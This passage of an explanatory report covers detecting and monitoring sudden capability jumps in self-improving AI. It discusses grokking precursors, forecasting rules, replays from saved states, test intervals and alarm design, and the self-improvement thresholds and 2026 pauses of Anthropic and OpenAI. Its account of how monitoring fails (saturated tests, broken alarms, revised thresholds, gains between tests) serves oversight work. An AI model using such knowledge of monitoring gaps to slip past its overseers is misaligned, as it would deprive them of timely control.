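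Nanda and colleagues took the finished network apart to find out how it added. It turned each number into an angle on a circle, added the angles, and chose the answer c that best matched the total. It did this on five circles at once, on which each number is multiplied by 14, 35, 41, 42 or 52 before it becomes an angle. With w = 2πk/113 for each of these multipliers k, the network's preference for an answer c is roughly a weighted sum of the terms

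cos(w(a + b − c)),

which all reach their maximum when c is the right answer.

This gave them two measures to apply to copies of the network saved earlier in training. The restricted loss is the network's error when it can use only the five circles, and it falls as the new method becomes able to solve the task on its own. The excluded loss is the error on the training pairs when the network can use everything except the five circles, and it rises as the network stops relying on memory.

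| Passes through the data | Error on unseen pairs | What the two measures show |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1,400 | high | the network memorises and does not use the circles |
| 1,400 to 9,400 | high and flat | excluded loss rises and restricted loss starts to fall |
| 9,400 to 14,000 | drops suddenly | the network sheds what it had memorised |

For 8,000 passes, the network was building the method that later ended the plateau. The jump came when weight decay, a training pressure towards small weights, removed the memorised answers. Without such a pressure, the network never made the jump.

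Nobody could have used these measures as a warning, because calculating them requires the five multipliers, which Nanda and colleagues found in the trained network. They also wrote that they had no general way to predict when the jump would come. A similar curve may also have a different cause. *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon* (2026) analyses a simpler model in which the useful feature may be nearly complete while leftover noise still holds down accuracy on new examples.

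*Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (Barak, Edelman and colleagues, 2022) studies a task that looks like pure guesswork. Each example is a string of 50 bits, and its label depends only on whether three of those bits contain an even or odd number of ones. The learner is not told which three, and there are 19,600 possible sets. A wrong guess gives no hint of how close it was, because even a set with two of the right bits predicts the label no better than a coin toss.

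Neural networks nevertheless solved such tasks after a long plateau and a sudden drop in error. To test whether they had found the answer by chance, Barak and colleagues timed a million trials of one set-up. A random search is as likely to succeed on its first guess as on any later one, so it would have finished within a tenth of the median time in about 67,000 of the trials. None of the networks finished near the start. The waiting time also depended mostly on a network's initial weights and hardly on which examples it saw. Widening the networks stopped speeding them up beyond a certain point, whereas a random search would have kept getting faster with more parallel guesses.

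Training adjusts each weight according to an average over many examples, and this average differs slightly between the three relevant bits and the others. Each adjustment is too small to affect the score, but they add up. Barak and colleagues tracked the largest distance any weight had moved from its starting value. This distance grew steadily during the plateau, and it behaved differently when they trained a network on random labels. Unlike the measures for modular addition, it can be calculated without knowing the solution.

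Comparing waiting times helps even an observer who can't look inside a system. If some of many fresh copies of a learner succeed very quickly, the learner may be guessing. If none succeeds early and most succeed at about the same time, it is probably accumulating something. In that case the hazard rate rises during the plateau.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* describes work that found a similar pattern in language models, with the circuits for recalling facts forming during a plateau in factual knowledge, before recall improved rapidly. It adds that nearly all such evidence is retrospective, because researchers identify the precursor in a finished model and then trace it back through saved copies.

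### Forecasts fixed in advance

A sign found after a jump may seem to predict it because the researcher picked that sign from many candidates. Xu (2026), in *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry*, reports that a measure of curvature, based on how the error changes as the weights move, rises 600 to 1,600 steps before grokking, while loss and accuracy give no warning. But artificially raising the curvature did not make the jump happen sooner. *Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation* (2026) notes that no earlier explanation of grokking had provided a single measure that precedes the jump in controlled experiments, predicts it with a stated accuracy, and has a stable threshold across tasks.

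In the strictest test so far, Howe (2026, *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*) published each forecasting rule before running the experiments that tested it. The ability being forecast is a simple kind of copying. If a text contains "A B" and "A" appears again later, the model should predict "B". Earlier research had shown that a component that looks back at the previous token forms before this ability, so Howe used it as a sign that the ability was coming.

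Howe trained 30 small language models with identical settings and different random starts. They learned to copy between steps 5,650 and 7,400. The component crossed a fixed threshold a median of 975 steps earlier, and the order in which this happened across the models almost exactly matched the order in which they learned to copy. A threshold on the training loss matched the order equally well, but it was crossed only 50 steps before the models learned to copy, when the jump was already under way.

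At that point, the rule was that the ability would arrive 825 to 1,125 steps after the alarm. It held for all ten new models with a different size and less repetition in their data, and for nine of ten trained on a different artificial language. Howe then tried to make the rule fail, and found that halving the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, made the gap 2.27 times as long. Across 80 runs, the alarm instead came after a roughly constant share of the steps leading up to the jump, with a median of 84%. The revised rule puts the jump at between 1.11 and 1.36 times the step of the alarm, so an alarm at step 5,000 means a jump between steps 5,550 and 6,800. In a further test at a new learning rate, all five models fell within the range.

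This gives real warning, but only for about the last sixth of the wait, and it assumes that the ability will arrive. Howe trained ten models that had no way to learn copying, using a language in which looking at the previous token is useful in itself. The component formed in all ten and set off a false alarm each time. Requiring a slight early improvement in copying as well removed the false alarms. Grokking was harder to predict. In one set of runs, networks that would never generalise showed more apparent progress than those that were about to, and no rule kept false alarms down to 5%. Another measure needed no knowledge of the solution and at first gave 34,200 steps of warning, but it failed its confirmation test because it had mostly been responding to changes that Howe had made to the training.

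Howe acknowledges that the method works only for abilities with a known precursor, and that most abilities of concern have no known precursor. A large developer also trains each model only once, so it has no otherwise matching runs that failed to develop the ability, on which to measure false alarms. The evidence from larger models is limited to seeing the component appear before the ability. In saved versions of OLMo-2, a public language model that Howe did not train, the component was present after one billion tokens of training, when the model still could not copy, and the model could copy in the version saved at 21 billion tokens.

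### Replaying from saved states

An observer who doesn't know what to look for inside a system can save its complete state at regular intervals, restart several copies from each save with new random numbers, and count how many make the jump within a fixed time. If copies from later saves jump more often, the system was getting closer to the jump during the plateau, whatever the mechanism.

Richard Lenski's long-term experiment with the gut bacterium *Escherichia coli* is the best-known example. Lenski started twelve populations from one ancestor in 1988 and has had them moved to fresh broth every day since. According to National Geographic's *History restricts and guides the evolution of innovations*, his laboratory takes samples every 500 generations and keeps them alive in a freezer. The broth contains a little glucose, which the bacteria eat, and citrate, which *E. coli* normally cannot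 use when oxygen is present. By generation 31,500, bacteria in one population had evolved to eat the citrate. Leon, D'Alton and colleagues (2018) point out in *Innovation in an E. coli evolution experiment* that it was still the only one of the twelve to do so after 30 years.

Blount, Borland and Lenski (2008), in *Historical contingency and the evolution of a key innovation*, considered two explanations. The ability might depend on one extremely rare mutation, which could have happened at any time. Or it might need an ordinary mutation that works only in bacteria that already have certain other mutations. Under the first explanation, bacteria from every generation should be equally likely to make the jump, while under the second, bacteria from later generations should be more likely to.

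Blount and colleagues thawed bacteria from different generations and let them evolve again. None of 8.4 trillion ancestral cells gained the ability, so the ancestor's rate of gaining it is unlikely to be above one in 2.8 trillion cells. None of 9 trillion cells descended from 60 samples taken in the first 15,000 generations gained it either. Bacteria from later samples evolved it significantly more often. Blount and colleagues concluded that a preparatory mutation had arisen by generation 20,000, at least 11,500 generations before anyone saw the ability. This mutation did not make the bacteria mutate faster in general.

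The same test would work on a learning program. Suppose an observer restarts a learner 20 times from each of ten states saved during a plateau. Six of the 200 runs make the jump, all from the later five states. If the starting state made no difference, the chance that all six would come from the later half would be about 1.4%. Schmidhuber did not report such a test of his 1994 runs.

Replay takes a lot of computation when jumps are rare, since most copies never jump. It also needs a complete record, including the environment. An observer can restore a maze exactly, but not the websites and users that an AI agent dealt with a month ago.

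A version that needs less computing power gives every saved state the same short period of extra training. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) starts identical runs of 500 training updates from successive stages of a language model's pretraining. Some runs reward correct answers and others give rewards at random. At an early stage, neither helps. Later, rewarding correct answers raises the score substantially while random rewards still do little, which suggests that the model has acquired the relevant knowledge but does not yet use it reliably. *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes a related forecast across model sizes. A little extra training on a task makes the ability appear in smaller models than usual. Researchers used the size of this shift to predict whether the ability would appear in models trained with up to four times as much computing power.

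### Learners that leave no sign

All these signs exist because the learner keeps something from attempts that did not improve its score. A neural network keeps tiny changes to its weights, and a population of bacteria keeps mutations. A random search with a fixed bias keeps nothing, so copies restarted from the end of a plateau do no better than copies restarted from the beginning, and even an observer with full access to the system would find no early sign of a jump.

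Levin search gets closer to a solution with each failure, because each failure rules out a program for the current time limit. But the solution itself does not change before the search reaches it. In the Towers of Hanoi run, for example, the probability of the first general solver stayed the same until the burst.

| Learner | What it keeps from failed attempts | Where a sign might appear |
|---|---|---|
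| Random search with a fixed bias | nothing | nowhere |
| Levin search | which programs have failed, and in how much time | in the time limit, for a solution the observer can name |
| Neural network in training | small changes to its weights | in weight movement, known precursors and replays |
| Schmidhuber's 1994 learner | surviving changes to its probabilities, and stored data | in the probability of a named solution, and in replays |
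| Archive of agents that rewrite their own code | the code of earlier agents | in the scores of an agent's descendants, and in replays |

In Schmidhuber's learner, the stack of surviving changes grew at about its usual rate during one of the two maze bursts, so its growth may not be a reliable sign of a jump. In an archive of agents, the Huxley-Gödel Machine's clade score may rise while the best agent's score does not, so it could be an early sign. Both kinds of system also change at random, and a surviving change may lead away from the next discovery as easily as towards it.

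Language-model systems with a frozen model fall between the two extremes. If the model keeps proposing changes to the same program and the system discards every failure, the search has no memory, although each guess is far better than a blind one. If the system records its attempts and includes them in the next request, it can accumulate partial results. An observer can distinguish the two cases by restarting the system from an early save and a late one and comparing the runs.

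A sign that a system is ready for a jump does not show when the jump will happen. The citrate-eating bacteria appeared at least 11,500 generations after the preparatory mutation, and the final step also depended on chance.

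## How often to test and what should raise an alarm

Observers who cannot rule out a jump, and who may get little warning from inside the system, have to rely on regular tests. Before the first test, they need to decide how to measure the time between tests, how often to test, what should raise an alarm, and how to respond to each alarm.

### Choosing a clock

An observer can schedule tests by calendar time, by the computation the system has used, or by the number of changes it has made to itself.

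Testing at fixed calendar intervals is the simplest schedule, and it works as long as the system improves at a constant pace. If the system speeds up, more progress happens between tests. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR found that scores for Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. At that pace, six months brings about as much progress as eleven months used to.

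Scheduling tests by the amount of computation used solves part of the problem, because a faster computer brings the next test forward. But a self-improving learner may also improve more with each step of computation. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the speed-up at Anthropic, so a schedule based on training compute would not have added any tests.

Counting self-modifications is a more relevant way to schedule tests, but most modifications lead nowhere. In Schmidhuber's thirty-variable run, an observer who tested after every thousand changes would have run about 37 tests in the first million steps but only about four per million by step 10 million, so testing would have been most frequent long before the burst. Counting only surviving changes works better. During the maze burst the stack grew from 25 entries to 32, so a test at each new entry would have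 run about every 350,000 steps. This method misses whatever the learner prepares in its work cells, because that leaves no entry on the stack.

Each clock can miss a speed-up that another would catch, so an observer can run all three and test as soon as any one of them runs out.

### Choosing an interval

The maze run with clean inputs shows how much the interval between tests affects what an observer sees. The table gives the learner's best trip, in time steps, as it would have appeared under two testing schedules.

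| Millions of steps so far | Tests every 5 million steps | Tests every million steps |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 83 | 83 |
| 8 | – | 83 |
| 9 | – | 68 |
| 10 | 57 | 57 |
| 11 | – | 32 |

On the sparse schedule, the whole burst up to step 10 million looks like one improvement of 26 steps. The observer would not learn of the 32-step trip until step 15 million.

To derive an interval, the observer needs two levels of performance. One is a limit that the system must not reach before the observer has prepared for it. The other is an alarm level short of that limit, and the distance between them is the safety margin M. In the worst case, the system is just short of the alarm level at one test. The next test comes after an interval I, and the response takes a further time r. If g is the fastest plausible rate of gain, the system may gain g(I + r) before anyone stops it. This must not exceed the margin,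 so

I ≤ M/g − r.

Suppose the maze observer sets the limit at a trip of 40 steps and the alarm at 65, a margin of 25, and needs 200,000 steps to respond. During the burst, the record trip fell from 73 steps to 32 in 2.47 million steps, or 16.6 per million. At that rate, the record would fall by 25 in about 1.5 million steps. Subtracting the response time leaves a maximum interval between tests of about 1.3 million steps.

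That is too long, because the record does not fall smoothly. The last record of the burst cut 18 steps in one go. If J is the largest single gain the observer expects, the margin has to cover it as well:

I ≤ (M − J)/g − r.

With J = 18 and g = 11 per million steps, taken from the earlier, smaller gains, the interval shrinks to about 440,000 steps.

An observer who tests less often than this may still get a warning in time, by luck. With tests at steps 5, 10 and 15 million, the alarm at 65 would have gone off at step 10 million, half a million steps before the learner passed the limit. With tests at steps 4, 9 and 14 million, the learner would have been at 68 on the second test and far past the limit on the third.

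These figures for g and J come from the burst, so they weren't available during the plateau. The rate measured during a plateau is zero, and with g = 0 the rule sets no upper limit on the interval between tests. The observer has to take g from elsewhere, such as the system's earlier bursts or those of similar systems.

No margin is certain to be wide enough. At the end of the plateau, the learner could in principle have gone straight from 83 steps to the best possible 14. Only a wider margin lowers the chance of crossing it in a single jump, and testing more often doesn't help. For example, if there is a 16% chance of a new record in the next million steps, and one record in twenty is large enough to cross the whole margin, the chance of crossing it in a single jump is 0.8%, whether the observer tests once in that time or a hundred times.

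### Testing more after the first new record

The maze plateau lasted 5.28 million steps, but once it ended, the next five records came 0.3 to 0.8 million steps apart. The first record after a long plateau is therefore a reason to test more often immediately, before anyone knows whether it is an isolated improvement or the start of a burst.

How much more often to test is harder to say. Cutting the interval to a tenth of the plateau's length would have worked well in this run, with no more than two records between tests. With corrupted inputs, that interval would have been too long, since a tenth of the plateau is 53 million steps and the learner set 13 records in about 100 million. In the Towers of Hanoi run, OOPS went almost 28 billion steps before its sixth success and then solved 24 more tasks within 20,000 steps. No practical fraction of that plateau would have been short enough to test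 between those successes.

When a score takes no extra work to record, such as the length of a trip through the maze, the observer can log it continuously and run the full tests whenever it reaches a new record. When tests take a lot of resources, a small test that takes few can run continuously and trigger the large one.

The extra tests also need a stopping rule. In the run with corrupted inputs, the record improved from 51 to 50 during the plateau, and that minor gain would have triggered extra tests too. An observer might return to the ordinary schedule after, say, ten short intervals without another record.

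### Choosing the alarms

An alarm can watch performance, the inputs to the system, or its internal state.

| Alarm on | Example | What it misses | What sets it off falsely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance | first record after a plateau | gains above the top of the test | noisy scores and trivial records |
| Inputs | more chips, or a new underlying model | better use of the same inputs | extra chips that bring no gain |
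| Internal state | a known precursor, or a named solution growing more likely | discoveries nobody has thought of | precursors that lead nowhere |

Alarms based on performance come late, because the discovery has already happened by the time performance improves. Alarms based on inputs can come before any gain and suit systems whose operators add resources in large steps, but they would have missed much of what happened at Anthropic. Alarms based on a system's internals can also come early, but they can be false. Howe's precursor for copying, for example, formed in all ten of the models that had no way to learn to copy.

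When real jumps are rare, false alarms can take up far more time than real ones. Suppose a weekly test detects 80% of jumps and raises a false alarm in 5% of ordinary weeks, and that a jump happens once in 200 weeks. Over 2,000 weeks, the test would catch eight of the ten jumps and raise about 100 false alarms. If every alarm meant a two-week pause, the operator would lose about a tenth of the total time, almost all of it to false alarms.

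A second, independent test with the same error rates would confirm six of the eight real alarms and only five of the 100 false ones. An operator who paused only after confirmation would lose about 1% of the time but miss two more jumps. A retest is therefore a sensible first response where a short delay does little harm, but a poor one where the system could cross the limit while the second test is running.

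### Deciding the response in advance

The plan should state in advance who decides how to respond to an alarm, what they will do, and what conditions would let the system resume. If the operator makes these choices only after an alarm, the system will have just become more valuable, and pausing it will mean giving up the most.

The operator first saves the system's complete state, before later changes overwrite it, and then retests the system on tasks it has not seen. If the retest confirms the gain, the operator can freeze self-modification so that the system cannot build on its latest discovery, while continuing to use it for ordinary work.

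Restoring an older state is a drastic step and may not prevent another jump. A state saved late in a plateau may already contain the preparation for the jump, and if so, the restored system is likely to jump again. Restoring a program also doesn't undo what it has done to its environment. Old states are more useful for diagnosis, because copies restarted from them can show when the system became ready to jump. Schmidhuber's rollback rule can't replace these measures, because it undoes changes when rewards slow down and would therefore keep the changes that caused a burst.

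Before the system resumes, the operator also has to set new alarm levels, because the old alarm has already gone off and the system is now closer to the limit.

### The thresholds and schedules companies use

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026; version 3.4, effective 8 July) sets the most detailed threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. AI meets it if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if Anthropic observes or expects progress at twice the normal rate, plausibly because of automation and likely to accelerate further. Doubling the rate means making two years' progress in one. If a normal year multiplies effective computing power by 9, through more hardware and better algorithms, a doubled year multiplies it by 81.

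Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, covering its models up to a date no more than 30 days earlier. Between reports, it has 30 days to publish an analysis after determining that an internal model poses significantly greater risks than those it has already analysed, though the model may have become riskier some time before that determination. Just before a new report appears, the last one can be seven months out of date. If progress is 1.9 times as fast as before, those seven months bring about as much progress as thirteen months did at the old pace.

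OpenAI's threshold is higher than Anthropic's. The April 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework* defines the "Critical" level for self-improvement as fully automated AI research. The evidence can be an agent that works as a superhuman research scientist, or a new generation of models produced in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. A company whose rate of progress had quadrupled would pass Anthropic's threshold but not this speed test. OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before it releases a model at the lower "High" level, and at Critical it must also have them during development. *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* objects that the speed test is a lagging indicator, and that self-improvement was the only tracked category with no outside evaluator for GPT-5.5.

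OpenAI was rewriting its safety framework in August 2026, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). The company currently ties tests to stages of development. *Managing frontier AI risk* (OpenAI, 2026) requires a safety review before a model moves from research to use by employees, and another before public release. Under this approach, a company that builds models twice as fast also reviews them twice as often. Fixed testing dates would not adjust in this way. However, reviews at each stage do not limit how much capability a model can gain within a stage.

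In the same year, OpenAI acted on an alarm about a different ability, cybersecurity. It announced that it could not rule out that a model had reached the Critical level, and its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) cites this preliminary evidence among its reasons for strengthening safeguards throughout training. A "cannot rule out" alarm suits a system whose abilities may jump because it goes off while the evidence is still ambiguous, though it also causes more false alarms.

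RBC-Ukraine's *OpenAI готова відмовитися від надрозуму, якщо людство не зможе його контролювати* reports that OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its strongest models in September. At the end of November, OpenAI proposed that all leading developers prove their safeguards adequate before crossing each of a series of capability thresholds. It treated perplexity as the nearest thing to a measure of a model's intelligence. OpenAI would combine perplexity with other tests, which is necessary because perplexity did not reflect the company's gains from reinforcement learning.

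*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), from Google DeepMind, states its assumption of gradual progress most openly. It uses the assumption to justify preparing for the next few increases in scale and leaving more powerful systems for later. The assumption is that progress is gradual relative to inputs, not calendar time, so an observer who shares it should schedule tests by inputs. The paper's plan for timing safeguards is to forecast when a model will reach a threshold, and those forecasts need to be in units of input too.

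Anthropic is less confident that change will be continuous. Its *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists as a limitation that relevant capabilities and tendencies "might change suddenly with scale". A report every three to six months is a weak defence against sudden changes, so the 30-day rule and tests during development have to provide the protection.

Legal requirements add to these voluntary policies. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a separate Frontier Governance Framework explaining how its practices fit California's frontier AI law and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. It kept the Preparedness Framework as the basis for both.

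### How monitoring fails

The most natural mistake is to test less often because nothing has happened. Suppose the maze observer had tested a million steps after the 83-step record and doubled the interval after every test that showed no new record. The tests would have come at steps 3.75, 5.75 and 9.75 million, and at the last one the observer would have found four new records at once. Most estimates of the chance of a record in the next million steps fall as a plateau goes on, which is some reason to test less often. But the interval should also depend on how fast the system could improve once the plateau ends, and a quiet period is little evidence of that.

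Tests also stop measuring progress once a system passes nearly every task, so a flat score near the top doesn't show that the system has stopped improving. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that the company's best task-based tests of AI research ability no longer distinguish between its models, and that Anthropic was less sure of its low risk rating as a result. Observers then have to rely on softer evidence. In informal polls and interviews, Anthropic's employees told METR that its best internal model made them about twelve times as productive, twice what they had reported a few months earlier. Such estimates have no maximum score, but people judge their own productivity poorly.

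An alarm can also break without anyone noticing. The August report disclosed an eleven-month gap in Anthropic's classifiers, the programs that screen for dangerous requests. The gap concerned chemical and biological weapons, but a broken alarm on research speed would be just as easy to miss. An observer can check an alarm by running it on saved states from before and after a past jump.

Gains made between tests have been the greatest difficulty, as events at Anthropic in 2026 show. The August report covered models up to 15 July and put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from those models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, explains that the private report's figures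 imply a factor of 1.97 by METR's calculation, though most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking the threshold had not been crossed.

Anthropic finished training two more internal models between August and October. In a 2 November filing for its stock market listing, it acknowledged that it had once recognised a significant acceleration only afterwards. On 10 November it declared the threshold met, based on what it expected from future models. If METR's less favoured reading is right, that was almost four months after the threshold was crossed.

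Benchmark scores can only show a doubling in the pace of progress late, because it takes several models to establish a trend, and the research behind those models is finished before they are scored. The measurement is also imprecise. METR estimated a factor of 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8, so it was unclear whether the pace had doubled. A lower alarm, for example at a factor of 1.5, would have given Anthropic time to act before the figure was disputed. Anthropic wrote in its policy that earlier thresholds with less demanding safeguards might be sensible, but it had not set any.

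Whoever sets a threshold can also change it. Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between 24 February and 8 July 2026, and the August report lists a revised threshold for automated AI research among the changes. A threshold written before anyone had seen such systems probably needed revising. But a company that revises its threshold while its models approach it should also report the result under the old version, so that readers can tell whether the system or the threshold has changed.

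At the end of November, Anthropic moved closer to the kind of plan described above. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that the company paused the general release of new advanced models. According to techtrenches.dev's *Same Song, New Ticker*, it also postponed pretraining of its next model from November to January, and will wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it in research to make later models more capable. The wait gives testers time to test the new model before it can contribute to its successor. It does not help with a jump during training, so the margin still has to cover everything a model might gain in a whole training run.

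The length of the pause depends on Anthropic's judgement. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, quotes its chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying that the pause may last longer if the company is "not satisfied" with its progress by January. The website techtrenches.dev objects that nobody outside the company saw the original start date or will see the new one, and that Anthropic alone decides which research counts as safety work and is exempt from the 14-day wait.

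Outside reviewers can answer part of this objection if they see the data. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its finding of very low risk, and in the August review METR again used private material to check the company's figures. But Anthropic redacted parts of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), so the public must rely on METR's statement that progress has roughly doubled and cannot work out from the published evidence when the next test should be.
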